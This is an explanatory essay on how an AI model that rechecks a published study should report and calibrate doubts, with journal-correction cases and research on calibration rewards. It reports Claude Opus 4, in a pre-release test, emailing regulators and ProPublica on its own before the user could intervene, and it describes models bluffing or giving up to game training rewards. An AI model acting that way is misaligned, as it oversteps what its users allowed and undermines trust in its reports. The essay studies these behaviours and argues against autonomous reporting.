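Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude and uses it in training. When it announced the January 2026 version, Anthropic wrote that it wants Claude to meet high standards of honesty, speak frankly and treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. These are all reasons not to hide the $6. The constitution also calls for calibrated confidence and recognises that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts. It asks Claude to examine convenient conclusions at least as hard as inconvenient ones, and an assistant could usefully apply this to its own reanalysis.

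OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively and not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

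In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a new passage under which the model should raise consequences users have overlooked and help them reflect, but should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision. Under that passage, the assistant would tell the official about the $6 and leave the funding decision to them.

If Mowshowitz is right about the similarity, the 2025 version is still a useful guide, and it has more specific advice on uncertainty. Its rule of thumb is that the model should express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and be more explicit when the stakes are high. It also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong.

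The invented values in the table above follow the same order, but the order alone doesn't determine a threshold. If the penalty for a false verdict were 2 instead of 20, the threshold for calling the paper wrong would fall from 95% to 50%. Somebody has to decide how much worse a confident mistake is than a hedged one, and that varies from user to user.

For factual questions, the 2025 version favours the positions with the strongest scientific support. That support usually comes from many independent studies that agree rather than from a single paper, so the assistant should mention other studies of training programmes, whatever it thinks of this one.

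Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. A reviewed paper with a 31% chance of being wrong is a difficult case. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe.

### What a good report contains

The report should give the exact difference and its uncertainty, because "I found a smaller effect" could mean $23 or $6. It should also explain what the assistant did, including any choice that might account for the difference and how many analyses it tried.

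The user also needs to know whether the assistant reproduced the published $24 before changing anything. If it didn't, the report should say that the assistant's own misunderstanding is still one of the most likely explanations for the apparent flaw.

The probability should refer to something definite, such as an error that changes the paper's conclusion. A "70% chance of problems" could refer to a misprint. The report should end with the check most likely to settle the matter. For the training study, a good answer might be:

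> The paper reports that training raised earnings by $24 a week. I analysed the same 2,000 workers and got $6, with a 95% confidence interval from −$10 to $22. I ran the same analysis twice from scratch and got the same answer. I haven't been able to reproduce the $24, so I don't know what causes the gap. The paper may have used a different measure of pay, or treated workers with no earnings record differently (I counted them as earning nothing). I may also have misread the data. I think there is roughly a 30% chance that the paper has an error that changes its conclusion. The paper's code would probably settle this. If you can get it, I can look for the step where our figures diverge. Until then, I'd treat the $24 as unconfirmed.

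The answer rounds 31% to 30% because the rates behind it are too uncertain to justify the extra digit. An overconfident assistant might have written this instead:

> The paper is wrong. The real effect is only $6 and isn't statistically significant, so the programme doesn't work. The authors seem to have exaggerated their findings.

The reanalysis is still compatible with a gain of up to $22, and the data don't show what the authors intended. The answer also leaves out that the assistant failed to reproduce the published figure.

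An evasive assistant might have written:

> The study found that training raised earnings by $24 a week. Research results can depend on the methods used, and you may want to consult an expert.

Every sentence is true, but the user doesn't learn that the assistant got a different number. An expert given only this answer wouldn't know what to look for either. The caution about methods would fit any study, so it gives the user no reason to doubt this one in particular.

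### Different users

The assistant should give every user the same estimates and the same probability. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that the factual parts of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases a question or which side they take. But the consequences of a mistake differ between users, and so do the steps they can take next.

**A patient deciding on treatment.** Suppose a trial reports that a drug reduces the share of patients who relapse within a year from 30% to 20%, but the assistant's reanalysis shows a reduction only to 27%. The chance of an error that changes the conclusion is again 31%. A patient who hears only about the doubt might stop taking a drug that works. If B is 9 and C is 30, the threshold is 77%, so the assistant should not mention the doubt on its own. If the assistant adds that the patient should not change anything before talking to their doctor,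 C falls to 2 and the threshold to 18%, so the doubt is worth mentioning.

The 2025 Model Spec similarly advises giving medical information but leaving definitive advice to a licensed professional. The assistant can still suggest a question for the user to ask at the appointment, such as whether the case for the drug depends on this trial or whether several others support it.

The threshold for telling a student about a possible flaw is low, because a false alarm takes up an afternoon and the student may learn something from it. The assistant can show all its working and let the student try the next check, such as repeating the analysis with overtime included. If the student is writing an essay on what the paper found, the essay should still give the figure as $24. The student can add that they could not reproduce the figure, but should not write that an AI had refuted it.

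A journalist on deadline may read only the first sentence of the assistant's reply and quote it without the rest. "I got $6, not $24" could easily become a headline about a debunked study. The assistant should put its uncertainty in the same sentence as its estimate: "I got $6 instead of $24, but I can't yet tell whether the mistake is mine or the paper's."

The next check should also fit the time available. Getting the authors' code may take days, but trying the other pay column takes minutes. If that doesn't explain the gap, the journalist can attribute the $24 to the authors, avoid building the story on it and leave out the $6 until someone has explained it. A 31% chance that the study is wrong is far too low to report an error, but it is a good reason not to present the $24 as established fact.

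If a campaigner wants the paper discredited, the assistant can help write a critical leaflet, because both versions of the Model Spec let users ask for one side of an argument. The 2025 version gives the example of a user who wants a case for limiting buildings to three storeys. The assistant can truthfully include the sentence "An AI reanalysis did not reproduce the reported $24, and the authors should publish their code." It should not write that the study has been refuted, because that would mislead the leaflet's readers, and the 2025 honesty rule covers third parties as well as users.

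The assistant should also tell the campaigner, outside the leaflet, that the paper is more likely to be sound than wrong and that the authors' code could embarrass the campaign. The analysis itself is the greater danger, because agents can reach the verdict a user asks for. If the campaigner asks for a method that makes the effect disappear, the assistant should report every version it tried, including those that gave about $24.

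If the user is **the paper's own author**, they have the code and the original records, and may be able to explain the gap in an hour. A private false alarm does them little harm, while a real error is much better found before other people rely on the paper. If B is 49 and C is 1, the threshold is 2%, so the assistant should raise even small doubts. It can skip most of the background and name the columns, the number of workers and the treatment of missing records, since the author will know which of these looks wrong.

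Authors usually hope to hear that their work is fine, but the 2025 Model Spec rules out even white lies and calls for the model to be a "firm sounding board" when someone wants a critique of their work. The assistant should also test the author's explanation before accepting it. If the author replies that the team used pay including overtime, the assistant can run the analysis with that column and check whether the result is $24.

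## Whether to go beyond the user

An official who hears that the assistant got $6 instead of the published $24 can act on it, but other officials who rely on the published figure won't find out unless someone tells the economists or their journal. The user is nearly always the right person to do that, because they know what they are free to disclose, can answer questions months later and can be held responsible for a false complaint. The assistant can help by drafting the letter and advising on whom to send it to first.

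### How people report errors

Researchers who find a problem usually write to the authors first. An email asking which pay column the economists used might settle the matter, and if the economists did make a mistake, they can ask the journal for a correction themselves. The email should include the code that produced the $6 figure and focus on the most important discrepancy.

If the authors don't reply within a few weeks, or their reply doesn't explain the gap, the next step is to contact the journal's editor. COPE advises editors who suspect fabricated data in a published article to ask the authors for an explanation and the raw data, and then contact the authors' institution if the answer is unsatisfactory. It also tells editors to take anonymous complaints seriously if they are specific. A critic can instead submit a formal comment, which the journal reviews and may print with the authors'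 reply.

Editors don't always act. A post on a statistics blog, *False claims in a published no corrections no consequences* (2026), calls a paper in *Management Science* fatally flawed. The paper reported that companies with high sustainability outperform others in the long term. It has more than 6,000 citations and remains uncorrected.

Critics who are tired of waiting can go public. On PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers, anyone can comment, anonymously if they wish. Its rules require comments to rest on facts that readers can verify and forbid accusations of misconduct. Social media has no such rules, and criticism posted there can start a separate dispute. Retraction Watch's *Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction* (2026) describes how three economists criticised a paper on Sweden's ban on buying sex, to the journal and on Twitter. The paper's author complained of an extensive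 attack on social media. The critics replied that they had never met him and that their posts were about the research. The journal eventually retracted the paper, but accounts differ on whether it began investigating because of the critics' evidence or the author's complaint about them.

Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, normally sends a draft to the authors it criticises and invites their comments before publishing. But when the bloggers suspected fraud in four papers co-written by Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor, they took their concerns privately to Harvard, which could secure the original files. That was in 2021, and they published only in June 2023, after the university had investigated. For one study, they showed that rows in the spreadsheet were out of order and that traces left by Excel suggested someone had moved them between experimental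 groups.

Gino denied falsifying data. In August 2023 she sued Harvard and the three bloggers for at least $25 million, partly for defamation. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed all the claims against the bloggers, treating their conclusions as interpretations of evidence they had shown readers, and in 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure. But the claims against the bloggers had taken more than a year to dismiss, and they had needed donations to pay their lawyers. A user who calls the economists frauds because of an assistant's analysis would have much weaker evidence and couldn't expect donations to cover legal fees.

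### What a journal establishes before it retracts

On 1 December 2026 the *American Economic Review* retracted *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019), which had hundreds of citations. The paper studied a programme that sent Italian managers to American companies in the 1950s. It compared firms that took part with firms that an unexpected budget cut had excluded, and reported that those that took part performed better for at least fifteen years.

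The challenge came from Davide Cantoni, an economic historian in Munich, who went to the archives the paper cites. His comment, *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Cantoni 2026), was printed in the same issue as the retraction. It reports no evidence that the programme was limited to five provinces or that 1,275 managers travelled. The programme seems to have been much smaller. Cantoni could not locate the records of which firms and people took part. Giorcelli responded with images of documents from the 1950s, several of which had features of digital typesetting.

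According to Retraction Watch's *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026), the journal began to investigate in early 2025 and took more than a year and a half to reach a decision. Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026) describes the investigation. The editor asked Giorcelli about the images. When her answers did not resolve the doubts, the journal hired an independent font specialist, who concluded that nine of the ten images contained at least some text from the digital era and that someone had probably replaced text in the tenth. The editor also found the original sources of two images, neither of which matched what Giorcelli had supplied, and informed her university, UCLA.

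According to the retraction notice, the journal retracted the paper because the editor had lost confidence in the results. The journal first needed evidence that the paper's sources were unreliable, confirmation from someone other than the critic, and an answer from the author. It did not have to prove who had altered the images or why, which is for the university to determine. The university declined to comment, citing the integrity of its evaluation process. Giorcelli contests the retraction.

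An assistant that reran the paper's code would probably have found nothing wrong. The evidence came from visits to archives and from images that the author sent only after Cantoni objected. Someone had to keep asking questions for months, which an assistant can't do in a single conversation.

The same journal had retracted another paper in 2023 after other researchers found undocumented changes in its code. Adrien Matray, the author responsible for the code, accepted that it contained an error but called the error unintentional. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Author contests own retraction note after ‘unintentional errors’*, nobody could recover earlier versions of the files to find out where the error came from. Matray told Retraction Watch, in *Econ study retracted after researchers find ‘undocumented alterations in the code’* (2023), that retraction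 had not been his decision. He argued that COPE's guidelines might not call for retraction because the corrections left the results unchanged. Even with a cooperative author and an attentive editor, the people involved could disagree about the right remedy for an error they all acknowledged.

### Reporting an inconsistency without alleging intent

Suppose the assistant has traced the gap to the miscounted supervisors and is 97% sure that this is an error that changes the conclusion. If one in fifty such errors is deliberate, the chance of fraud is only about 2% (0.97 × 0.02). The one-in-fifty figure is invented, but even if one in five were deliberate, an accusation of fraud would be false about 80% of the time.

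A letter to the economists might therefore read:

> Line 212 of your code sets "trained" to 1 for 100 supervisors who are not on the enrolment list. When I set it to 0 and change nothing else, the estimated gain falls from $24 to $6 a week. Have I missed a reason for this coding?

The economists can answer this letter without defending their honesty. If they did falsify the data, the letter still contains everything a journal or university would need to start asking about it. An allegation of fraud adds no information, exposes the sender to a lawsuit, and may make innocent authors stop cooperating when the user needs their records. Cantoni's abstract is a good model because it reports that in one image the "letter forms match a computer font" and leaves readers to consider how that happened.

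The assistant should show the same restraint when it talks to the user privately, because users forward what it writes. If a user asks whether the study was fraudulent, it can answer that the data do not show intent.

Sometimes a user has a good reason not to write to the authors first. If the evidence points to deliberate changes to the data and the authors control the only copies of the records, an early letter could give someone time to destroy the records. The user should then take the evidence to the university's research integrity office, as Data Colada did, rather than to the public.

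### Models that have reported on their own

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how it tested the model before release. In one test, the model worked as an assistant in a simulated pharmaceutical company and found documents showing that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company would report 87 such events, affecting 3.1% of patients in its drug trial, when the true number was 142, or 5.0%. The model found the documents while looking into a simulated user's simple question, which was only loosely related to them.

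The model emailed the FDA and a government inspector general, and copied in the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organisation ProPublica. It did all this in a single turn, before the user could intervene. The system prompt, an operator's standing instructions to a model, had told it to act boldly and "follow your conscience". Anthropic saw similar but somewhat less extreme actions with subtler prompts.

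Anthropic's testers had invented the company, the drug and the deaths, but the email was persuasive. It cited an internal memo and board minutes, and its numbers were consistent, since both percentages imply a trial with about 2,800 patients. If a model in a real company had received the same documents, as a training exercise or a malicious forgery, it would have sent the FDA an equally persuasive email about a fraud that never happened. Anthropic calls such reporting "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warns that it could misfire if users give the model incomplete or misleading information.

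Anthropic also used an automated classifier to count how often models took surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. In 414 test conversations, it found 58 cases for Claude Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. The rates range from 9% to 14%, but many of the conversations were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so ordinary users would see far fewer cases. The count includes any drastic action, not just reports to outsiders. The gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 could easily be due to chance.

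Other developers' models also report misconduct without being asked. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) placed agents from several model families in staged cases of misconduct and found that reporting rates varied widely between families. Telling an agent to act morally made reporting much more common. Agents reported less often when their task was more complex, or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow that offered obvious alternatives. An operator can therefore prevent some unrequested emails by giving the assistant a way to raise concerns inside the organisation.

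Newer models may behave differently, and developers have not always become more confident in them. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents did not involve letters to regulators, but they are a reason to hesitate before giving models more freedom to act on their own judgement.

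### What developers ask for

In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic accepts that Claude could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, once it has exhausted other options. But for now Anthropic asks Claude to more or less rule this out. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could do great damage, and that society has made no arrangements for such reports. Claude may still openly refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong.

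OpenAI took a similar position in its October 2025 Model Spec. It wants models to limit the harm from their errors by controlling side effects, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. It also bars models from appointing themselves enforcers of law or morality, such as by whistleblowing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that an agent has to fill in details its instructions leave out, while carefully controlling its real-world effects. An agent told to "check this paper and deal with any problems" would have to decide what "deal with" includes. On this approach, it could write corrected code and draft a letter to the editor, but should ask before sending the letter.

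These rules concern reports that nobody has requested. If a user reads a letter the assistant has drafted and tells the assistant to send it, the user has made the report. If a journal sets up an assistant to check submissions, telling the editor about an error is its job.

### Whether assistants should report on their own

The strongest argument for letting an assistant report a flaw on its own involves harm to patients. Suppose a trial's published result depends on a coding error, the drug does nothing, and 10,000 people a year take it instead of one that works. The assistant's user works for the manufacturer and decides to keep quiet. The patients have no part in the conversation, so an assistant that considers only the user ignores nearly all of the harm. Anyone who thinks a human statistician in this position would be obliged to speak up, but an assistant should stay silent, needs to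 explain the difference.

Part of the explanation is that such cases are rare. Most users who ask for a check want to know about errors, and many will pass them on if the assistant explains who is at risk and drafts a letter. Autonomous reporting makes a difference only when the user refuses to report the error. The assistant can also refuse to help the manufacturer prepare misleading documents, which limits its part in the harm without accusing anyone.

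**False alarms** are a bigger problem for an assistant than for a statistician, because one model may check a vast number of papers. With the invented rates used earlier, an assistant that checked 100,000 papers would contradict 26,000 of them, including 18,000 that were sound. If it wrote to an editor each time and each letter took two hours to handle, the false alarms alone would take 36,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. If it repeated the same misreading for many users, editors would also receive duplicate complaints.

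A stricter standard of evidence would greatly reduce the number of false alarms. If the assistant wrote only when it had traced the gap to a plain mistake, it would send about 6,700 letters, and 200 would be wrong. Many journals would welcome complaints that accurate. So false alarms are a good argument against reporting by assistants whose error rates nobody has measured, but not necessarily against reporting by better ones.

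Forged evidence is harder to handle because it can pass every check the assistant performs on the file. A rival of the economists could edit their data to put 100 supervisors in the trained group and then ask for an audit. The assistant would find the line, confirm that it explains the whole gap and report a mistake with 97% confidence. That confidence would be justified only if nobody had tampered with the file. Once people know that assistants send complaints on their own, they have a reason to forge evidence, since they could make an accusation without signing it. The assistant could expose this forgery by comparing the file with the copy in the journal's archive. It often can't do the same for internal memos or unpublished trial data, which are the documents most likely to reveal a danger to patients.

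A report also needs **someone to receive it**. Editors already accept anonymous complaints, so an assistant with specific evidence could submit one. But editors and investigators have follow-up questions. If an editor asked how the assistant had handled missing records, there might be no answer because the conversation had ended, or the answer might come from a new copy of the model that had never seen the file. No agency is set up to interview an AI witness, and it is unclear whether the user, the operator or the developer would be liable if the accusation were false. A developer could employ people to review an assistant's concerns before anything left the company, but they would have to read users' private files.

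Going beyond the user could breach the user's **confidentiality**. Users show assistants unpublished data, patients' records and manuscripts they are reviewing in confidence. Some may be employees gathering evidence against their own company, and a premature email could expose them. Confidentiality has exceptions for doctors and lawyers when someone is in serious danger, so it can't by itself justify silence in every case. But those exceptions are public rules that patients and clients can learn about in advance.

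Users would also share fewer files if assistants reported errors themselves. Suppose people show assistants files containing 100 serious errors a year, and report 40 of them after the assistant points them out. If assistants reported every error they saw, and 70% of those people stopped sharing files as a result, only 30 errors would be reported. People with something to hide, whom the policy was meant to catch, would be the most likely to stop sharing.

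These arguments favour the developers' current rule for flaws in published studies. The assistant should tell the user clearly about the flaw, urge them to report it if it endangers others, and leave the reporting to them. The case would be different if the assistant had a measured and very low false-alarm rate and access to original records, the recipient could question it, and users knew the policy before they shared anything. Forgery and confidentiality would probably remain obstacles the longest, because a lower false-alarm rate would not remove them.

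### Mass audits

A user who audits thousands of papers has already decided to look for errors in other people's work. The main question is what to publish about authors who never asked for their work to be checked.

The Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort to find errors in papers with AI, is named after a 2024 study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. The study estimated that people take in 34,700 nanograms of one chemical a day and compared this with a daily safety limit of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For a 60-kilogram adult, the limit is 420,000 nanograms, but the study gave it as 42,000. Exposure therefore appeared to be 83% of the limit instead of 8%. A language model can find this kind of error in seconds, and correcting it helps anyone who was about to throw out their utensils because of the study. According to Kaurov and Oreskes, the project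 is also testing whether AI can check published mathematical proofs at scale.

Gibney (2025) reported in *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* that the project had analysed about 500 papers and was contacting authors privately. A second project, YesNoError, had analysed more than 37,000 papers in two months and listed flagged ones on its website, many before any person had checked them. Nick Brown, a researcher who investigates errors in papers, looked at 40 of the flagged papers and found 14 false positives.

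Psychologists were arguing about whether to publicly post errors found by software before language models were involved. In 2016 a researcher at Tilburg University ran statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the other numbers in a paper, on more than 50,000 articles and posted the results on PubPeer. The German Psychological Society objected that nobody had consulted the authors first and that wrong comments were hard to remove. Statcheck follows fixed rules, so an author could work out why it had flagged a result. A language model can raise any kind of objection, so authors have to answer each one separately.

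The burden on authors can be heavy even when a checker is good. At the rates Bianchi and colleagues measured for their GPT-5 checker, a researcher with 50 papers would receive about 233 flags, 39 of them false. Answering them at half an hour each would take almost three working weeks, and only about 63 of the flags would concern substantive problems. With a worse checker, the researcher would spend most of that time on the checker's mistakes, as may have happened in the astrophysics audit, but an author who ignores the flags may appear to have no defence.

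Readers may also trust the results too much. Kaurov and Oreskes point out that people may see an AI auditor as impartial and competent. But someone chooses which papers it reads and what it looks for. They suggest that the first comprehensive audit could come from a government watchdog or a think tank, but also from an anti-science group or a corporation that wants to undermine trust in research. They would prefer scientists to take the lead. They also mention a review of the herbicide glyphosate that employees of Monsanto, its manufacturer, had ghostwritten. The review continued to influence citations, policy documents and Wikipedia pages after the ghostwriting became public, so an audit that only publishes a list of errors may not stop people from relying on the papers.

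The obvious safeguard is for a person to confirm each flag before anyone publishes it with the paper's name. That moves the work of checking from the authors to the auditor, who chose to create it. But at the GPT-5 checker's rate, 37,000 papers would produce about 172,000 flags, which would take one person nearly 50 years of full-time work to check at half an hour each. Auditors could make this manageable by confirming only the flags that would change a paper's conclusion, and either leaving the misprints unpublished or sending them privately to authors who want them.

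Many audits don't need to name papers. To estimate how common errors are, an auditor can have specialists check a random sample and publish the error rate, as Bianchi and colleagues did with 60 papers. Names are necessary only for correcting particular papers. In that case the auditor, like any other critic, should first confirm the error, then write to the authors, allow them a few weeks to reply, and publish their answer next to the finding. The auditor should also publish the checker's false-alarm rate and the number of papers in which it found no errors, so that readers can judge how reliable its flags are.

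## Training an assistant to state the right confidence

An assistant that reports a 31% chance of a serious error gives an official useful advice only if about 31% of the papers given that figure have one. In the earlier example, the figure was calculated using Bayes' rule and invented error rates. A real assistant seldom knows its error rates, so it has to estimate the chance itself, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that AI verifiers do this badly. Developers can train models to estimate it better, but the results depend on what they reward and which papers they use in training.

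### Calibration, accuracy, hedging and modesty

Suppose an assistant reviews 100 papers, 10 of which have a conclusion-changing error.

An assistant's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right. If 10 of 100 papers are flawed and the assistant calls all 100 sound, it is 90% accurate but has found none of the flaws. If it also says it is 99% sure of each verdict, it is overconfident.

An assistant is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. Suppose ten papers in a set of 100 are wrong. An assistant that gives every paper a 10% chance of being wrong is perfectly calibrated on this set, but its user can't tell which papers to worry about. A more useful assistant might give 45% to 20 papers, nine of which are wrong, and about 1% to the other 80, one of which is wrong. It is just as well calibrated and has much better resolution, meaning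 that its probabilities better separate the wrong papers from the sound ones.

If the assistant hedges by writing "there may be some issues" about each of 100 papers, nobody can check its calibration. The phrase is too vague, and one reader will take it to mean a 5% chance of a flaw while another takes it to mean 60%.

Modesty here means claiming less confidence than the evidence supports. Suppose the assistant finds what looks like a plain mistake in each of 100 papers, and 97 of the papers really are wrong. If it says it is 70% sure each time to be polite, it is off by 27 points, the same error as saying 97% when only 70 are wrong.

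### Why rewarding correct answers teaches guessing

Developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this score encourages bluffing. Suppose the assistant has to name the cause of the gap between $24 and $6, and knows only that it is one of four equally likely causes. A guess earns 0.25 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing has the higher average score however small the chance of being right, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Of ten influential benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth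 gives partial credit.

In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by giving four leading models of late 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. With the safeguard, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but judging from its scores, its wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%. A developer choosing between the two versions on accuracy would pick the one without the safeguard, which gives about three times as many wrong answers.

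They propose penalising errors and telling the model the penalty. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). By the earlier rule for voicing a doubt, answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. For the official who needs 95% certainty before hearing that a paper is wrong, the penalty would be 19. Even with lower penalties of 3 and 9, stated in the question, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by always saying "I don't know".

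### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Penalties of this kind teach a model when to speak, but a user also needs an accurate probability. A model can be trained to give one by penalizing it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

Let p be the probability that the paper is wrong, given everything the assistant knows, and q the probability it states. It loses (1 − q)² if the paper is wrong and q² if the paper is sound, so its expected loss is:

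p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pq + q², which is the same as:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The number the assistant states doesn't affect the second term. The first term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so stating the honest probability gives the smallest expected loss. If p is 31%, the expected loss is 0.21 for saying 31%, 0.28 for saying 5% and 0.65 for saying 97%.

The second term also gives the assistant a reason to investigate. It is 0.21 when p is 31% but only 0.03 when p is 3% or 97%. If the assistant traces the gap to its cause, p usually ends up near one of those extremes, which lowers the loss.

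Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if an assistant can expect to do best by stating the probability it believes. The squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false) has this property, but the plain gap does not. If the assistant believes p and states q, its expected loss under the plain gap is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + q(1 − 2p). When p is below one half, this loss falls as q falls, so an assistant that believed 31% would do best to say 0%.

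The logarithmic score is also proper. The assistant loses −ln q if the paper is wrong and −ln(1 − q) if it is sound, and setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero again gives q = p. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat near-certainty. An assistant that is 99% sure that a sound paper is wrong loses 0.98 on the Brier score and 4.6 on the logarithmic score. At 99.99%, the Brier loss is almost the same, but the logarithmic loss doubles to 9.2. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, which causes trouble in training, although it sounds attractive for a tool that might accuse people of mistakes.

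### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the usual reward for correct answers. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q that the answer is right. Software then compares the answer with the known one and calculates the reward:

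- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- −q² if the answer is wrong

A model that states 90% confidence scores 0.99 if its answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. At 30% confidence, the scores are 0.51 and −0.09. The training algorithm samples several responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, it earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward encourages both accuracy and calibration, and that a similar reward can be built from any bounded proper scoring rule.

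The relative weights of accuracy and calibration in the reward matter. A model rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that training small models with the Brier or logarithmic score alone drove accuracy to nearly zero.

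Counting the Brier part twice causes a subtler problem. An honest attempt then earns p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. Giving up earns zero, so the reward favors giving up on hard questions. In one of the experiments, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. Some responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. When the Brier part was counted once, as Damani and colleagues did, accuracy was 20% on the hardest questions and 63% on the easiest.

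An assistant that only estimates the chance that a paper is wrong can't cheat like this, because it can't make the paper wrong. The Brier score alone is safe here. If the assistant must also give a corrected estimate and its confidence in it, it needs the reward for correctness too. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the right label is known, training directly on a scoring rule reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning, with less noise. A developer could therefore train the probability directly and keep reinforcement learning for the investigation, such as choosing which code to run.

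### How well it works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

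The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
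| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain would have the same error, so this one probably claimed near-certainty almost every time. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the error only to 0.34, so adding "be calibrated" to a prompt probably won't help much.

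The fall from 0.37 to 0.03 overstates how much the model learned about individual questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy that gave 62% confidence every time would have scored 0.24. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how often it was right overall, and much less from learning which answers were likely to be wrong.

SciPredict, a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, illustrates why that second skill matters. Models matched experts in accuracy, but their confidence did not track their accuracy. A user who acted only on the models' most confident predictions would have gained little accuracy.

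On new tasks, the error after training was 0.21, half what it was before but still large. If an assistant says 31% when the right figure could easily be 10% or 52%, the official will sometimes make the wrong decision. The model also contradicted itself more on unfamiliar material. When it gave several mutually exclusive answers to the same question, its confidence in them tended to add up to more than 100%. An assistant might similarly give a 60% chance that a coding error is the main cause of a gap and a 60% chance that missing data is the main cause of the same gap.

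A newer method, from Lee and Lee's *RL-ARC* (2026), reduces the error somewhat further by having the model state two confidences, one in its answer and one in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the model loses reward when the two differ. If the answer is wrong, it loses reward for stating confidence in its reasoning. Lee and Lee trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on other subjects, where its calibration error was 0.48 after ordinary training, 0.22 with RLCR and 0.17 with their method. Accuracy was about 47%, 51% and 52%, respectively.

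Part of that improvement may come from training the model to state lower confidence in general. If both extra penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would get the highest average reward by stating 40%. That corrects a model that is usually overconfident, but it would make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

Tan and colleagues show that developers can also make a proper score asymmetric, so that honesty still earns the best expected score but a small overstatement is penalized more than an equal understatement. The models' errors mostly shifted in the intended direction. Using such a score to keep an assistant from wrongly accusing economists of a mistake would count the harm of a false accusation twice. That harm already raises the confidence the assistant needs before it speaks, and the score would also lower the confidence it states.

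### What to train on

An assistant that checks papers needs training examples where someone knows the answer. Four kinds are available, but using any one alone would teach the assistant a bad habit.

| Training papers | What the label measures | What the assistant might wrongly learn |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with planted errors | Whether someone altered the paper, and where | Every paper has a mistake, usually a familiar one that clashes with the surrounding text |
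| Papers verified as reproducible | Whether the data and code give the reported numbers | Published results are right, including their design and interpretation |
| Corrections that authors confirmed | Whether someone noticed an error and the authors admitted it | Real errors are conspicuous, and uncorrected papers are sound |
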